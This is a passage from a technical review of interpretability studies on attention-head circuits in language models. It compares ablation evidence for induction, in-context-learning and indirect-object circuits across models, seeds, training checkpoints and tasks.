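The groups in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* are much smaller. Xu screened heads for attention to the token that induction should copy and removed those above the threshold. For the GPT-2-style model, Xu instead removed the top six heads in the participation-ratio ranking, which are three induction heads and three previous-token heads. The table shows accuracy on the synthetic text.

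| Model | Heads removed | Normal accuracy | After removal | After removing random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% | – |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The pattern is consistent, but these tests use the same kind of text as the synthetic tests above and have the same low baselines. In OLMo 1B, correct predictions fell from 20 to 1. The result for Pythia 410M isn't independent evidence, because Xu used that model to set the threshold.

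Each control is a single random set of heads. To see how much results vary between random sets, Xu drew eight more as controls for a larger group of heads, those with an induction selectivity of at least 10. In OLMo 1B, accuracy after removing a random set stayed between 0.75% and 1.95%. In Pythia 1B, it ranged from 0.65% to 36%. The intact Pythia model scores 4.05%, so removing one random set made it about nine times more accurate, while removing another did nearly as much damage as removing the 11 selected heads, which reduced accuracy to zero.

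Xu looked for the cause of this improvement but couldn't find it. The improvement suggests that Pythia 1B can copy much better than its baseline implies and that other heads normally interfere with copying. An ablation might therefore lower accuracy by strengthening that interference, not only by removing heads that copy.

OLMoE has the weakest comparison in the table, because removing four random heads lowered accuracy by 3.5 of the 4.8 points. That draw may have been unlucky, because none of the nine random sets in the larger test on the same model reduced accuracy below 3.85%. Xu also removed the four selected heads on natural text, at positions where the correct token had already appeared. Accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as it did with random heads from the same layers. This is better evidence than the synthetic result because the model can do the natural-text task.

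Xu also removed eight or nine previous-token heads in each of the three larger models, and induction accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3%. This is consistent with induction heads reading from previous-token heads, but other explanations are possible. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some heads are in both the previous-token and induction sets. The reported control values are also identical to those in the induction-head experiment, although a control matched to the previous-token heads would need more heads in different layers. The values probably come from that experiment, in which case the previous-token result has no control of its own.

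The screen seems better than clustering at finding heads for a known task. On the same synthetic texts, the three screened heads in OLMo 1B brought accuracy closer to zero than the five clustered heads. The screened heads are in layers 2, 4 and 12, so a cluster confined to layer 0 couldn't have included any of them.

### A circuit for in-context learning

The most thorough tests of connections come from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave models up to a dozen sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. The model then had to label a new sentence. They studied three models with three to four billion parameters and proposed that several families of heads work together:

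1. About 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers copy each sentence's class (pleasant or complaint) to the position of its label.
2. Two heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 "reader" heads in later layers attend from the end of the prompt to labels with a matching class, and copy them.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the label that appeared most recently.

Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. In Qwen3-4B, removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Elsewhere they report a normal margin of 0.68 nats on prompts with twelve examples, so the readers appear to account for roughly all of the margin. Removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

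They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, which Xu didn't do. However, their confidence intervals describe variation between prompts, not between random sets of heads. The roles also belong to large groups of heads. Removing any single reader reduced performance by at most 0.09 nats, and removing six of the writers had no more effect than removing six random heads.

To find out what the connections carry, the researchers changed one thing in the prompt and copied only part of the resulting activity into a normal run. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, the values at the label positions in layers 21–29 carried 86% of the effect on the margin. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the effect passed mainly through the keys, and those in layers 21–29 carried 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. Replacing a sentence with another of the same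 class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

This shows that where the later heads attend depends on the class and what they copy depends on the label, which group ablations can't show.

They also traced a connection from the two heads that process the new sentence. Changing that sentence to the other class shifted the margin by 1.33 nats, and moving only these two heads' outputs into the normal run produced 0.53 of this. Random pairs of heads produced less than 0.05. Gao and Gao then repeated the transfer while holding the queries of all heads in layers 24–35 at their normal values, and the effect fell from 0.53 to 0.04. About 93% of the two heads' influence therefore passes through later queries (Q-composition). Because the test held the queries of whole layers fixed, it doesn't establish which individual heads read the two heads' outputs.

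They also cut connections and found that 60% of the effect of changing a class passes through the readers, so the other 40% must take other routes. They report that the named heads alone reproduce the behaviour, which is the only direct evidence of sufficiency in the four papers.

Gao and Gao were less successful in predicting the effect of removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects in the last six layers. They expected the margin to fall by 0.3–0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. They count this as weak support. Their account seems to describe the families better than it predicts the effects of particular heads.

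Gao and Gao found this circuit by tracing a known behaviour and then naming the heads. Their results show that a circuit made of labelled families of heads can pass demanding tests, but they don't show that clustering would have found this one.

### The tests side by side

Only Gao and Gao tested connections between heads. The candidates found by clustering or screening have at most passed tests of necessity. Xu alone wrote both papers on clustered and screened heads, and Wang alone wrote the paper on communities. All four papers are preprints with public code, so other researchers could fairly easily rerun the ablations with more controls.

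| Study | How the authors found the group | Size | Effect | Control | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, dense models, synthetic text | Co-activation clusters | 5 and 25 heads | Loss up 1.85 and 2.69 | Up 0.60 and 1.47, same layers | Necessity |
| Xu, dense models, natural text | Co-activation clusters | 10 and 9 heads | Loss up 1.44 and 0.05 | Down 0.12 and 0.24, apparently from any layer | Necessity |
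| Xu, OLMoE | Co-activation cluster on similarly routed texts | 22 heads | Loss down 0.65 | Down 0.08, apparently from any layer | Necessity (failed) |
| Wang, GPT-2 small | Community in a graph of weight-based links | 30 heads | 94.7% of copying gain lost | 1.9%, same layers | Necessity |
| Wang, five other models | Communities in the same kind of graph | 25–443 heads | 86–109% lost | 2–97%, same layers where possible | Necessity |
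| Wang, six models | Directions that many components use | 2 directions | 82–96% lost | 0.1–3%, random directions | Necessity of shared directions |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, three larger models | Screen for induction attention | 3–4 heads | Accuracy falls from 1–4.8% to 0–0.25% | 1.3–4.4%, same layers, one set each | Necessity |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, three larger models | Screen for previous-token attention | 8–9 heads | Accuracy falls to 0–0.3% | Probably none of its own | Necessity |
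| Gao and Gao, readers | Tracing from the behaviour | 20 heads | Margin down 0.74 | Up 0.02, same layers | Necessity |
| Gao and Gao, heads for the new sentence | Tracing from the behaviour | 2 heads | 40% of a class change, nearly all through later queries | Under 4%, random pairs | Connections |
| Gao and Gao, whole circuit | Tracing from the behaviour | All named heads | The heads alone reproduce the behaviour | – | Sufficiency |

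## Whether a circuit holds for other inputs, training runs and models

Most tests of candidate circuits remove heads from one trained model on one kind of text, which leaves open what carries over elsewhere, such as to a newer model. Three things could carry over: the individual heads, so that head 5.5 does the same job in both models; the families, with different heads in them; or the pattern of links, such as previous-token heads writing to the keys of induction heads. The evidence so far suggests that individual heads carry over worst, but it is less clear how well families and links do.

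### Six training runs of one model

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds, and all six models learned to recall the code word. In each model, Xu selected the heads whose participation ratio changed most as it learned the task.

| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
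| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

The identified heads are all in the first layer in one model and in the last three layers in the other five. A few head numbers recur across models, such as 7.13, but this is probably a coincidence. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a head's number within its layer has no shared meaning across training runs.

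Xu then ablated each model's selected heads in the other models, and reports that each model depends only on its own heads. The detailed figures, which cover seeds 42 and 271, support this for the seed-42 model but not for the seed-271 model. In the earlier ablation, the seed-42 model nearly lost the ability to do the task without its own four layer-0 heads, but removing the heads selected for seed 271 barely changed its accuracy (from 0.843 to 0.838). In the seed-271 model, removing its own heads reduced accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, and removing the seed-42 heads instead reduced it to 0.251.

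Xu concludes that the four layer-0 heads are common to both circuits. Since head numbers are arbitrary, it seems more likely that the seed-271 model depends on many of its layer-0 heads. The randomly chosen control heads for that model came from layers 6 and 7, so removing them can't distinguish between these explanations, but removing other sets of four heads from layer 0 would.

The families may still be the same in all six models. In the seed-42 model, the selected heads attend from the question back to the code word, but Xu reports this measurement for that model only. The late-layer heads in the other models may also attend this way, or they may complete a computation that earlier heads began. The difference in layout could also affect behaviour. On a harder version of the task, the seed-271 model had an accuracy of 0.66 and the seed-42 model 0.33, but two models are too few to attribute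 this difference to the circuits.

### Changes within one training run

Which heads perform induction can also change while a single model trains. Xu screened every head for induction at about ten checkpoints in each of three models, and compared the first set of heads to pass with the final set. The Jaccard index of the two sets (the number of heads in both divided by the number in either) was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

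The models have similar values, but their induction heads changed differently during training. OLMo 1B started with one induction head, kept it, and added two more. OLMoE lost its two strongest early induction heads, whose selectivities fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Xu also found that two-thirds of the final induction heads already passed the screen after 0.3–2% of training. An early checkpoint can therefore be used to find most of the final induction heads, but some of the others found there will later drop out.

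A head that loses its induction pattern may still matter for induction. Xu's ablations suggest that early induction heads stop mattering if they turn into first-token heads but still matter if they turn into duplicate-token heads, which a screen for induction attention would miss.

Further training on similar text changed much less. Xu continued training a GPT-2-style model on a second collection of English web text, and the same five heads passed the induction screen before and after. This extra training covered only about half a billion tokens. A longer run, or one on computer code, might have changed more.

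In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that the Pythia models' algorithm for the indirect-object task stayed stable during training, even as the heads that carried it out changed.

### When a head matters and when its pattern forms

If heads developed their attention pattern and their function at the same time, researchers could use the pattern to tell when a circuit formed. To test whether they do, Xu took heads labeled at the end of training and ablated them at earlier checkpoints, again comparing them with five random sets of heads.

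| Model and tokens seen | Final label | Selectivity at the time | z-score, loss | z-score, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, 2 billion | First-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| Pythia 1B, 2 billion | First-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMoE, 419 billion | First-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 838 billion | First-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |
| Pythia 1B, 1 billion | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |

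In OLMo 1B, the heads that later became first-token heads attended less to the first token than to an average position. Removing them still reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads did, but the loss was about the same as for the controls. In OLMoE, the heads' selectivity rose sixfold between two checkpoints, while the effect of removing them on accuracy barely changed.

Xu describes the OLMo result as function without form, but the ablation measured how well the model predicted text, which doesn't show whether the heads were acting as an attention sink. They may have been doing something else at the early checkpoint and become first-token heads later. This is quite plausible, because Xu also found that some early induction heads end up as first-token heads. Labelling the heads again at the early checkpoint, with all six attention targets, would help to settle the question.

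The previous-token heads in Pythia 1B had the opposite mismatch. Their pattern was already sharp, but removing them lowered the loss and did no measurable damage to accuracy. Xu says the cause is unclear. One possibility is that no later part of the model was using their output yet. At the same checkpoint, the strongest induction head's selectivity was only 3.9, and it didn't reach 172 until about six billion tokens into training. If so, removing the previous-token heads should start to do damage once the induction heads have formed. By the end of training, removing previous-token heads does eliminate the model's induction.

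### Different inputs for the same task

Circuits can also differ because the researcher searched on different text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only how common the tokens were. The models had to continue sequences of the form "A B C D … A B C" with D, and the tokens came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. Three ACDC searches per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

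The circuits contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Someone who compared only their diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Three further results count against this:

- Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands.
- The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters.
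- Activity from a run on one band could replace activity from a run on another without disrupting the task.

Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits, probably because a small change in the text can determine which of two interchangeable connections ACDC keeps. Researchers can reduce this variation by repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Before interpreting differences between conditions, they should also compare them with the differences between repeats.

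These tests could have been too weak to detect separate mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

Word frequency is a fairly mild change, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites two studies of the indirect-object task in which the input mattered more. A 2024 study found that the published circuit fails on some ordinary inputs, and a 2026 study found that the circuits for individual prompts fall into several groups. A circuit found on one sentence template therefore needs testing on others, even if the task is nominally the same.

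### Different tasks with the same heads

The same heads may affect each other differently when the task changes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, told models whether a graph had arrows from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. They used one instruction to ask whether A leads to C through B, and another to ask whether there was a direct arrow from A to C. The facts stayed the same, so only the instruction could change how the model used them.

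In each model they selected three heads and one later point in the residual stream, and described their roles with two measures. Influence is how strongly one site affects a later one:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^+ - z_j^-}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the activity at site $j$ after shifting the output of site $i$ by $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, respectively. Both are measured along a fixed direction that separates the two instructions. A site's importance is how much mean-ablating it reduces the model's preference for the correct answer.

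In a Falcon model with 1.5 billion parameters, when the instruction changed, the first head's influence on the third rose from 0.011 to 0.024, and its influence on the second went from −0.015 to 0.001. These figures include effects that pass through other heads and MLPs, so they don't measure the direct connections alone.

Mohapatra and Bassett compared the two measures by treating a model's six influence values as one vector and its four importance values as another. They calculated the angle by which each vector turned when the instruction changed. The influence vector turned 30° more than the importance vector in Gemma-2 9B, 14° more in Llama-3.1 8B, 12° more in Qwen3 14B, and 0.8° more in a larger Falcon model.

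This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the entry for the point in the residual stream accounts for 97.8–99.95% of the squared length of the importance vectors. The heads therefore have little effect on the angle between two of these vectors. If both have 97.8% of their squared length in that entry, with the same sign, the angle can't exceed about 17°. At 99.95%, the limit is under 3°.

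A second experiment gives better evidence that the link itself changes. Mohapatra and Bassett switched the task inside Gemma and Qwen by adding a vector to their early activity, without changing the written instruction. The same heads then responded to different facts. For each prompt, the researchers also estimated how a change in one head's output affects a later head, with and without the switch. Predicting the later head's response from the estimate for the matching condition, rather than from the average of the two, reduced the error by 54% in Gemma but only 5% in Qwen.

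The experiments cover only a few heads per model, and the size of the effect varies. They still suggest that a link's measured strength is specific to the task used to measure it. Scores based on weights alone can't show how that strength changes between tasks.

### Swapping groups of heads between circuits

Conversely, different heads can do the same job. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts that list the contents of several boxes and then describe changes to them. If the peach starts in Box 1 and the text later says to put the watch there, the model should name both objects. Tang and colleagues traced one circuit in CodeLlama 13B for objects in the opening description and another for objects added later.

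Each circuit has four groups of heads. The first group gathers the position of the object, and the two middle groups carry this position to the end of the text. The last group uses it to attend to the object and raise the object's score. Tang and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller group. The circuits overlapped noticeably in the last two groups but shared very few heads in the first two.

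They then swapped one group at a time between the circuits and checked whether the model still ranked the correct objects highest. The earliest group scored best despite having little overlap, and Tang and colleagues conclude that its heads do a similar job in both circuits. They don't claim this about the other group with little overlap. A repeat of the test should also swap in random heads, because a circuit that barely depends on a group will work with almost any replacement.

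The link between the last two groups of heads also carried over. Tang and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that pass on the position of a described object, and found that these worked just as well for an added object. The two circuits can therefore pass on the same kind of information even though some of their heads differ.

### The same task in three model families

Xu used the indirect-object task again to test whether families carry over between models. In Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, Xu screened for four families from the GPT-2 circuit and mean-ablated each one. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. For two of the families, Xu also reports the average over ten random sets from the same layers, shown in brackets.

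| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

The most damaging family is different in each model, and Xu concludes that the models rely on different attention patterns for the same task. The previous-token row supports this best because its differences are so large.

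The case is weaker for S-inhibition heads. In OLMoE, removing them left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy is a poor measure for this model because its top prediction is often neither name. With no heads removed, it gets only 59% of the sentences right, yet it gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in nearly all of them. S-inhibition heads matter in all three models by at least one of the two measures, which suggests that this family does carry over.

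Xu repeated the comparison on three more tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share both a leading family and a similar effect size. The leading family varies less than this suggests, because previous-token heads lead in five of the 12.

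Three of those five are in OLMoE, and Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally build such tasks on previous-token heads. The evidence is strong for sequences, where removing these heads lowered accuracy by 58 points, compared with 2 for the task-specific heads. For cities, the drops were 38 and 9 points. For years, they were only 6 and 5, even though Xu removed eight previous-token heads and only five task-specific ones, and the logit difference fell slightly more when Xu removed the task-specific heads.

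The comparison uses only one trained model of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from chance differences between training runs. The six small models show that a new seed alone can move a circuit from the first layer to the last ones. Training several models of each kind would test this, but it takes a lot of compute at this size.

### Reusing labels and circuits

How much a researcher can reuse depends on how closely the new model is related to the old one. If the new model is a later version of the same model, trained a little further on similar text, the old list of heads is a reasonable starting point, and checking it by rerunning the screen takes little compute. If the new model was trained from a different seed, the old head numbers are useless, even if the architecture and data are identical, and the researcher has to label the heads again.

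A description of the circuit's mechanism is more useful than a list of its heads. For induction, a researcher can look for K-composition from previous-token heads in any transformer and test it by path patching. A model without this connection may still perform induction, because Q-composition can also produce it.

A rule for screening heads can also fail in another model. On the city task in Pythia 1B, removing the five heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy by 37 points. Four of the five were mainly first-token heads. When Xu excluded first-token heads and selected five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the rule seemed to find heads that help. The rule failed in OLMo 1B. All five of the original heads there were first-token heads, and removing three of them individually lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points. Removing the five heads selected under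 the rule had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating the selected heads one by one in each new model, although this can still miss heads that compensate for each other's removal.
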